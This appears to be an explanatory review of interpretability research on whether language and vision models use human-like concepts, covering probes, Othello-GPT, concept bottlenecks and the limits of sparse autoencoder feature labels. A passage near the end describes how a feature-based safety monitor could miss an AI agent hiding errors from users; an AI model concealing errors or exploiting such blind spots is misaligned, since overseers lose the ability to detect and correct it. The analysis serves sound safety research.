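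The result for typicality is less certain than the one for categories. It comes from the input embeddings, which don't reflect context, and similarity between two embeddings may be a poor measure of how typical an item is for a model. Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. That comparison probably favours the models, because its measure of efficiency partly rewards groupings whose members have similar embeddings, which the sorting algorithm is designed to produce. The study also left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their embeddings are not public.

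### Whether more capable models are easier to understand

Models' concepts may not keep getting closer to human ones as the models improve. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported a conjecture by Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, that interpretability falls, rises and falls again as models become more capable. Under this conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to form proper concepts and rely on confused ones. Models approaching human ability learn crisp concepts that people recognise, and models beyond that level learn increasingly alien ones.

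Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use, and that even what went on inside GPT-3 was very likely alien. The comparison of categories is evidence against a sweeping version of this claim, at least for everyday objects. But it provides little evidence about how a model reasons with those categories or about its goals, which matter more to Yudkowsky's argument.

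In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people understand the features of six vision models. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features, then picked the three that mattered most for classifying each of 559 photographs. Participants saw an artificial image that strongly activated a feature, along with nine real images and maps of where the feature responded. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, while others described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

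| Model | What it learned from | Locating the feature (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
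| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The four newer general-purpose models all did worse than ViT-B, an older model of the same size. Participants were worst at locating DINOv2's features and agreed least about what those features were, yet they were most confident about that model, so people can evidently find an explanation clear even when it is wrong.

Colin and colleagues found no correlation between how interpretable a model was and how well it performed on other tasks. Models were more interpretable when their features responded to small areas of an image and their broad categories matched people's judgements of similarity. Interpretability did not depend on how closely a model matched human perception of fine differences.

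The study compared only six models, so it could have missed any relationship that was not very strong, and it cannot trace a curve like Olah's. The test may also favour models that learned from labelled images, because the researchers chose features by how much they helped to classify images. The study is still evidence against assuming that better vision models will be easier to describe. The last part of Olah's curve remains untested, because none of the models in these studies is close to the most capable current ones.

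### When a list of human concepts is incomplete

Some researchers look for signs that a set of human concepts is incomplete. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, give the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distance from each pole. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but a diver who goes deeper gets closer to both. The flat-earther can't make sense of this without adding a third concept, depth.

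To find such cases, the researchers compare two known concepts with a feature that an SAE has found. Let Z be the similarity between the two known concepts, and S₁ and S₂ the similarity of each to the feature. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

Here the two distances oppose each other, so Z is negative. Depth opposes both distances, so S₁ and S₂ are negative and their product is positive. Z and S₁S₂ have different signs, which suggests that the two known concepts are not a complete explanation.

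Parisini and colleagues ran 50 simulations of a round world and 50 of a flat one, where depth has no effect on the two distances. Ordinary geometric similarity did not reliably distinguish the two worlds (p = 0.12), but a measure that gives more weight to directions that affect the model's prediction did (p = 0.005). They also report frustration in real language and vision tasks, where adding the missing concept changed how an interpretable model arranged the concepts it already had.

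This is a useful warning for a researcher who has chosen a list of concepts in advance, but it doesn't show that a model has concepts people lack. Depth is an ordinary concept that was not on the list. The same pattern of signs can arise when there is nothing new to learn. For example, if three parties compete for votes, each party's share tends to fall when another's rises, so all three relationships are negative.

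### Whether a model consists of nameable features

All these comparisons depend on a model having separate concepts to compare. A strong version of that assumption, the strong feature hypothesis, is that a network represents everything it uses as directions in its activations, and that each direction has a meaning people could name. If it were true, a complete list of labelled features would describe the whole model, and researchers could check the list for anything dangerous.

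Critics accept that many features are directions, but doubt that a list of them could ever fully describe a network. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes using six directions. A large enough SAE might instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Every label would be accurate, but the list would not show that the network represents colour and shape separately. Other directions may have a role only inside the computation, such as counting the steps a program has completed. Their meaning would be hard to guess from the inputs that activate them.

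A deeper objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something tacitly, without any part of it representing what it knows. Someone might explain how a program finds a legal chess move by saying that it has an internal picture of the board. But something then has to find a legal move on that internal board, and explaining this with another internal picture would only repeat the problem. At some point the program must find the move without relying on a further picture. Similarly, AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it prefers one move to another because of a long search, it may have a number for how good each move is, but no single state that represents the reason.

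A model could pursue a goal without representing it anywhere. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, although nothing inside them represents reproduction. This matters for safety because a search for a feature labelled "deception" or "power" could fail even in a model that reliably deceives people or seeks power.

The objection gives reason to doubt lists of features, but not necessarily explanations in human words. "It searched many moves ahead and this one came out best" is a good explanation in plain English, but it describes a procedure, which researchers would have to find by studying how the parts of the model work together.

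## What happens when the search starts from human concepts

Many interpretability methods require a researcher to first choose a human concept to look for. They can test whether a network represents that concept, but they cannot reveal one that the researcher left out. A poor choice can also mislead researchers about what they do find, as happened with a network trained on the board game Othello.

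### Where the human concept enters

A probe needs examples that somebody has already labelled, and it learns whatever in the activations best separates the labelled groups.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examines individual units in image models but takes their labels from a fixed list of objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. It compares the areas of an image where a unit is strongly active with the areas that people have marked as, say, "dog". If each area covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50 out of the 150 pixels that at least one of them covers, or 0.33. The unit gets the label with the largest overlap, and an overlap of only 0.04 is enough. A unit that responds to something missing from the list gets either no label or the label of a related concept, so a unit for wet surfaces might be labelled "road".

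In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues present Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that lets users define a concept with their own examples, in some cases just 30 pictures from an image search. TCAV produced the concept scores in the test with captioned photographs.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed set of named human concepts from the input, then uses only those predictions to produce its answer. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who named these models in 2020, used one to grade arthritis in knee X-rays through concepts such as bone spurs. A doctor who sees that the model missed a bone spur can correct that prediction and see how the grade changes.

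### What a TCAV score can reveal

To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's recognition of zebras, a researcher trains a linear classifier to find the direction v that separates striped images from random ones in the activations at one layer. For each zebra photograph x, S(x) is the rate at which the network's zebra score rises as the activation moves along v. Then

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

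If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8. The size of the increases doesn't affect the TCAV score, because the formula uses only the sign of S(x).

Even a meaningless set of images yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test ruled out "dotted", which had seemed important for identifying zebras.

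Experts can use the method to learn something new about a model. In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, one type of aneurysm had a fairly high score for mild cases, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The model did often grade mild cases as moderate, and the doctor the researchers consulted wanted it to give those aneurysms less weight.

TCAV scores cover only the concepts that someone thought to test. A score can also mislead about the tested concept, because the concept's direction captures whatever separates the user's examples from random images. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the direction largely captured suits.

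There is also less evidence that people understand these scores than Yeh and colleagues suggest when they describe the test with captioned photographs. According to the original paper, the 50 participants saw only saliency maps. The paper compares their answers with the TCAV scores themselves, not with other people's interpretations of them.

### Black and white in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction was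 illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The rate was 0.02% when the researchers left all games with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, out of the training data, so the network could not just have memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the activations, with each square labelled black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for the best probe of an untrained network. Nonlinear probes have an extra layer, so they can do more than add up weighted activations, and the best of them got only 1.7% wrong. They concluded that any internal representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form".

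*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same network but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes now got only 0.4% of squares wrong.

| Method | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of that square at that point in the game | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
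| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal. Suppose the network represents m and t as directions. A linear probe for colour then computes am + bt + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases, a + b + c and −a − b + c, add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two white cases, a − b + c and −a + b + c, also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, but a nonlinear one can in effect multiply m by t.

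Li and colleagues' measurements were correct, and Nanda and colleagues say the two sets of results do not contradict each other. The mistake was to infer from the poor results for black and white that the network did not represent the board linearly at all. "Mine" and "yours" suit the network's task better because the same rule for legal moves then applies whichever player is about to move.

The correct form also made the network easier to control. To make the network treat a disc as having changed sides, Li's group had adjusted its activations in repeated small steps, while Nanda's group just added a direction to them. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions had an average of 2.7 errors per position with no intervention, 0.12 with Li's method and 0.10 with Nanda's.

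Nanda and colleagues say this shows the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". But "mine" and "yours" are ordinary human concepts too, so the case shows that researchers can start from the wrong human concept but gives no example of a concept that people lack. The mistake was also unusually easy to correct. Nanda estimates in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the core results took about 20 hours of work. The researchers knew the true board after every move and could see that linear probes were missing something, whereas researchers studying a language model have no such record to check against.

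### Later work on Othello and Sudoku

Other researchers confirmed that networks trained on Othello represent the board. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) changed a network's predictions by altering its linear representation of the board at certain layers. They concluded that the network develops and uses this representation about halfway through its layers. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), they found linear representations of the board even in networks with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game. They report that they matched the models' features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy.

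The board is only part of the explanation, though. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. It may use shortcuts at that stage, since most of the remaining empty squares are more likely to be legal moves.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) also cites an earlier study of a version trained on championship games. That network might accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Cao and colleagues conclude that the board can be readable from a network that still relies largely on statistics about familiar games. However, Li's group had found the board harder to read in the championship network, where even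 nonlinear probes got at least 9.4% of squares wrong. The version trained on random games did not have these problems.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a transformer trained on Sudoku, which solves 97.5% of new puzzles. Linear probes for the digit in each cell, the obvious thing to look for on a grid, never exceeded 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit already appears in a given row, column or box were 100% accurate. These facts determine which digits are still possible in an empty cell, but not where the existing digits are. For example, the first row, first column and top-left box can all contain a 5 even if the corner cell they share does not.

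Kniazev and Fijalkow also tested whether the network uses this information. They took positions where it was about to place a digit in a cell and altered its activations to indicate that the digit was already in the cell's row, column and box. Its top prediction changed in 99% of cases. The better concepts were again familiar, since the rules of Sudoku mention rows, columns and boxes.

### Whether a probe reads a property or learns it

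A probe can also succeed when the network does not represent the chosen property. Given enough labelled examples, a flexible probe may learn to compute the property from other information in the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this.

Suppose the real task is to label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. In the control task, researchers assign each distinct word a random label, so that "cat" is always 7 and "ran" is always 3. The network cannot have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up after training it. A probe that still predicts them well must have learned them word by word.

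Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an early language model, linear and nonlinear probes both identified parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. But on the control task, where the labels were random, the linear probe was about 71% accurate and the nonlinear one about 93%. The nonlinear probe's selectivity was therefore less than 5 points, compared with 26 for the linear one, so its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

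A probe may also score well because the answer is easy to work out from the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each probe with a floor, the accuracy that can be reached from simple facts about the input. In Othello, a classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores later colour changes gets 80% of squares right. The linear black-and-white probe scored 74% in this comparison, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks those changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed about nine-tenths of the gap between its floor and a perfect score.

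Garg's results for language models are mixed. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama 2 model were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that used only short sequences of letters or words from the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-play written to reveal these attributes, so high accuracy does not show whether the model represents them. Probes for truth did better. After training on comparisons of numbers, they classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with 97% accuracy, while a classifier that used only the wording performed at chance.

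These checks can show that a probe's success is uninformative. They cannot tell a researcher which concept to try instead.

### How information leaks through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model may not avoid these problems, even though it computes its answer only from values for named concepts. Most such models pass on a probability for each concept rather than a yes or no, and the exact probability can carry information unrelated to the concept's name, which researchers call leakage.

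In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with images of handwritten digits. The model had only two named concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and had to decide whether other digits were odd or even. Both concepts are false for all those digits, so the model should have performed at chance, but it did clearly better. For example, suppose the first stage gives a 9 a 0.08 probability of being a 4, because the two look alike, and gives a 0 only 0.001. The second stage can then learn to treat 0.08 as a sign of an odd number. Someone who read the named concepts as an explanation would conclude that the model answered "odd" because the image looked slightly like a 4, even though 4 is even.

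Leakage also makes corrections less reliable. When a doctor replaces the model's 0.3 for "bone spur" with a 1, any other information in the 0.3 disappears, and the new grade may be less accurate.

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round every probability to 0 or 1, but this can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. In 2022, Marton Havasi and colleagues kept yes-or-no concepts but let each prediction depend on the earlier ones, and added a separate channel for useful information that the named concepts leave out. In 2025, Parisini and colleagues proposed ways to measure leakage. The same year, Antonio Almudévar and colleagues argued that these models never had a true bottleneck, because a component that predicts a concept may contain other information too. They added a training objective that discourages each component from keeping it.

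Leakage is some evidence that a list of human concepts is insufficient for a task, since the model gains accuracy by using information outside the list. But the leaked information can be familiar, as in Mahinpei's experiment, where it was about which digit was in the image. Havasi's separate channel shows that the list leaves something out, though the information in the channel still has no name.

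### Whether familiar findings reflect familiar searches

Pierucci and colleagues describe a "Fermi paradox of distributional semantics": neural networks could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet interpretability researchers keep finding concepts they already had, such as refusal, sentiment and truth. The name refers to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations if the galaxy has room for so many. Pierucci's group thinks the pattern may reflect where researchers have looked more than the models themselves.

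Pierucci and colleagues are right that a method which can return only familiar concepts will do so whatever else the model contains. This weakens some of the evidence for familiar concepts, but it doesn't show that models contain unfamiliar ones, and they expect a lot of overlap between human concepts and the model's. Searches based on human concepts can also fail in informative ways. In Othello and Sudoku, the poor results from linear probes were a sign that researchers had chosen the wrong concept, and in both cases researchers found a better one that was just as human. However, two games with rules written by people are weak evidence about language models.

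Some methods do not start from a human concept. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) argued that methods limited to human-labelled concepts have little power to discover anything. Their method cuts photographs of one class into patches, groups patches with similar activations and calculates a TCAV score for each group. They found that the most important concept for recognising basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training photographs they checked, 48 contained a jersey.

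This is a discovery, since nobody had asked about jerseys. But Ghorbani and colleagues also required their concepts to mean something to people. They tested this by asking 30 participants to describe groups of patches in one word, and on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. A method designed to meet that requirement is unlikely to report a concept that people lack. Pierucci and colleagues make the same point about unsupervised methods in general, which researchers often judge by whether they can give the results readable labels.

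Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are less open to this objection because they need no labels. In Othello, researchers can compare the features an SAE finds with the true board. An early attempt found only 9 of the 180 features expected if each of 60 squares had three possible states. In later work, about 36% of SAE features in the network's first layer matched a simple combination of known facts about the game almost perfectly, but only 7% did in the sixth layer. The unmatched features may be flaws in the SAE, complicated mixtures of familiar facts, or distinctions missing from the researchers' list, and the low percentage isn't enough to tell which.

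In *How GPT learns layer by layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) prefer sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to linear probes for features that combine several facts about an Othello game. They used SAEs to study the colour of discs and their stability, meaning whether the opponent can still flip them. Othello players already use the concept of stability, so even when an SAE takes researchers beyond the first concept they thought of, the new concept can still be a human one.

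Leaving out known concepts can make a method less accurate. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves in Othello without labelled examples, by measuring how far the network's activation shifted from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, their measure ranked the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Using features from the best of eight SAE designs raised this to 75%, but the scores for legal and illegal moves still overlapped considerably. Linear probes trained on labelled examples separated the two accurately.

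In 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. They were trying to reconcile conflicting results. In several studies, simple probes had beaten SAEs at detecting a property chosen in advance, such as harmful intent, and ordinary prompts had beaten them at steering a model. But SAEs had done well when researchers did not know what to look for, such as which properties of a headline attract readers. This makes sense, because a probe is trained on labelled examples of the distinction it has to find, whereas an SAE has to spread its features over everything in the activations.

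"Unknown" here means only that nobody specified the concept beforehand. In the work on headlines, a language model described each promising feature in English, and the researchers tested the description on new data. A feature with no accurate English description would probably have failed that test, even if it predicted readers' choices well.

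## How accurately short labels describe what a feature does

An SAE needs no human vocabulary until someone labels its features. A single SAE can have more than 70,000 features, and researchers now use language models to write most of the labels. The labels are typically a few words long. They often fit the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, but they describe its weaker activations and its effects much less accurately.

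### How language models write and score labels

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure:

1. Run the network on 50,000 texts and collect the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts, with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
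3. Give GPT-4 only the description and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of some other texts.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and the average in one layer was 0.147. One likely reason is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. When OpenAI adjusted directions in that layer until GPT-4 could describe them well, the average rose to 0.718. OpenAI also mentioned that neurons might represent "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for", and a low score is consistent with either explanation.

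Researchers now apply the same basic procedure to SAE features, usually with a wider choice of examples. The pipeline in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, samples texts from every level of activation, adds some in which the feature is inactive, and asks for a label of at most 20 words. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing. In each of the common tests, a judge model receives the label and some texts:

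| Test | What the judge does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a text | How well it separates active from inactive texts (chance = 0.5) |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens fit the label | How well it separates correct from incorrect marks (chance = 0.5) |
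| Purity | Rates how well each text fits the label | Whether the feature is most active on the texts that fit |

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features from a small language model on four collections of text. The average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 and the average detection score from 0.66 to 0.69. Labels of this quality are clearly better than guesses but leave a lot out.

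### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a label based only on the top examples can mislead. They looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In a set of questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, and in a collection of novels they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone using only one of these collections could have written a confident label, but the three labels would have had nothing in common.

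Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. For 25 neurons, both annotators found a pattern 80% of the time in the sentences that activated the neuron most strongly, compared with 14% for random sentences. But a neuron's pattern changed with the collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Random directions produced patterns just as often (82%). BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of BERT's activations, so each yields a different group of top sentences. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the direction. An SAE's directions are not random, and current pipelines also show the labeller weaker activations,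 but most still take their examples from one collection of text.

### Inputs that a label gets wrong

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-4 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted it, then put each one in a sentence and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the label.

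On average, the neurons were active for 64% of the words and phrases that matched their labels, and only 50% of what activated them matched the labels. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active for a sentence about Wednesday but not for one about Thursday, and it was also active for a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Two standard terms help to describe such errors. If somebody uses a feature to detect what its label describes, precision is the share of its activations that fit the label, and recall is the share of fitting cases that activate it. The neurons' average precision was thus 0.50 and their recall 0.64. (Huang and colleagues use the two names the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron.)

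The original scores missed these errors because each came from ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but its label is "2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If 1% of texts contain it, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the five will.

Vague wording makes some labels hard to test. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not cover mozzarella or lasagne. Huang and colleagues considered restricting labels to a more exact form of English, but pointed out that readers would then need training to understand them. They suggest that a programming language might be better, but do not propose new words.

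### Features with unexpected gaps

These results concern individual neurons, but *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports gaps in SAE features too. It uses a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could correctly give S as the first letter of "short".

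A different feature, 1085, was active instead. It responds to variants of the word "short", and its direction includes a small component of the direction for "starts with S". Removing feature 1085 strongly reduced the model's tendency to answer "S", but removing the feature had no significant effect after the researchers took the S component out of its direction. Chanin and colleagues use the term "feature absorption" for cases like this, where a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's function.

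Absorption happens because SAE training rewards using few features. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each must activate both at strength 1 for the word "short", so the penalty on total strength is 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can produce the same sum alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. It also leaves the "starts with S" feature inactive on a word that starts with S.

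Chanin and colleagues confirmed this explanation with artificial data. An SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE's feature for the general one switched off whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

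Later sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs reduce feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka SAEs, which must rebuild each activation from a small set of features, then again from larger sets that contain the smaller one. Specific features cannot fill gaps left by the general features in the smallest set, because the specific ones are not available at that stage. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found another weakness when it tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones.

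An accurate English description of feature 6510 could be "words that start with S, except 'short'", plus any other exceptions. It would use only familiar words, but the list of exceptions might be long, and a labeller who sees only examples where the feature is active would have no reason to look for them.

### What a safety monitor could miss

Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on such features to detect bias or deception. Suppose, for example, a company monitors an AI agent using a feature labeled "hiding an error from the user". The company checks 10,000 of the agent's work sessions, and the agent actually hid an error in 100 of them.

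| Invented counts | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hid an error | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Agent did not | 2 | 9,898 | 9,900 |
| Total | 42 | 9,958 | 10,000 |

Precision is 95% (40 of the 42 flagged sessions are correct), but recall is 40% (40 of the 100 true cases are flagged). Someone who reads the 42 flagged sessions will conclude that the label is excellent. Checking a random sample of 50 unflagged sessions is unlikely to change that impression, because it would contain on average only 0.3 of the 60 missed cases.

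A standard detection test would not reveal the problem either. A judge who knows which sessions fit the label would be right about 95% of the active sessions and 99.4% of the inactive ones. If the test gives the two groups equal weight, the label scores 97%, even though the monitor misses 60% of the sessions it is meant to catch. To measure recall, the company would have to collect, without using the feature, sessions in which the agent hid an error.

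The missed cases may also have something in common. If absorption is the cause, another feature, perhaps labeled "failed software tests", might be active instead whenever the agent hides a failed test. The monitor would then miss that kind of concealment every time, and running it on more sessions would not help.

### Labels that many features share

A label can also be true of a feature without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 hand-labelled SAE features from two language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.5 bits of information. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves the equivalent of a choice among about seven features.

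The labellers recorded some of the differences in separate notes, for example that certain "plural nouns" features respond mainly in algebra or in scientific contexts. Keeping only the short label discarded this information, even though it could be stated in ordinary English. The features came from a project that had studied grammatical agreement, so plural-noun features are probably more common in this collection than among SAE features in general. Some of the overlap is also harmless, because a network may represent the same property in several layers. But anyone who reads that a model "uses its plural-noun feature" cannot tell which of 101 structures the claim is about.

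### Labels that describe the input but not the effect

Most labels describe what activates a feature, and readers tend to assume that the network uses the feature to represent the same thing. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption on GPT-2 XL by copying activations from one sentence to another. If a group of neurons represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving those neurons the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

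The experiments covered numbers, verb tenses and the capitals of countries. Neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept had about the same effect as an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, except on numbers, where the labels did somewhat better. Neurons the researchers picked because their activations correlated with the relevant words had a much larger effect. The network therefore contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels identified them poorly.

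The same problem can affect SAE features. In 2024, Abhinav Menon and colleagues trained SAEs on small transformers that had learned artificial languages with exact grammars, such as strings of correctly matched brackets. Because the researchers knew the grammar, they could check whether a feature tracked a real property of the input. Some features did, but changing them did not always affect what the model computed. A label for a feature that had no effect could score perfectly on simulation or detection without describing how the model produces its output.

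One remedy is to label a feature's effects as well as the inputs that activate it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help to count sentences, and the label "full stops" fits equally well in both cases. Some labels in the collection that McCann examined already describe effects, such as "promotes singular verbs". In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues automated the labelling of effects by having a language model describe which words a feature makes more likely. They found that descriptions based on both inputs and outputs worked better overall than those based on inputs alone.

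Few researchers test labels by intervening on the model. A survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, lists ten studies that score labels by simulation but only three that score them by intervention. Describing a feature by its effects may also reveal little if the feature is in an early layer, because it may influence the output only through many later features.

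### Convincing labels for untrained networks

If high scores show that an SAE has found concepts the network learned, the scores should fall sharply for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights, then had a language model label 100 features from each SAE and take the fuzzing test.

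In many cases the scores were similar, especially for larger models. As a control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, so that the network could not recognise repeated words. Scores then fell close to chance.

The labels for the untrained networks could still be accurate. One feature had a label about the word "papers", and the examples that activated it most strongly all contained that word. A random network gives "papers" the same embedding every time, and some trace of that embedding remains after the random calculations that follow. An SAE can find this trace, and a language model can describe it correctly, but the label describes a regularity in the text rather than anything the network learned.

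Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, and some of these features had good labels, while features in random networks mostly stayed limited to one or a few tokens. The researchers therefore leave open the possibility that SAEs find something meaningful in trained models, and conclude only that an average label score is not evidence of it.

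Korznikov and colleagues reversed the experiment by using trained language models but making part of the SAE random. In one version the features' directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another they could move only a limited distance from those values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The rest of each SAE could still learn when to activate a feature, and the second version could also adjust its directions, so the result is less damaging than it may sound. But it shows that a score of 0.90 is little evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

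### Whether better scoring would help

Many of these problems come from the tests. Researchers have proposed better ones, but they first have to deal with how unstable the current scores are. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of test texts, labelling model and label wording together affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did. On one model, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the SAE's design for less than 7%. The ten features with the highest-scoring labels in one random draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as often as they would by chance.

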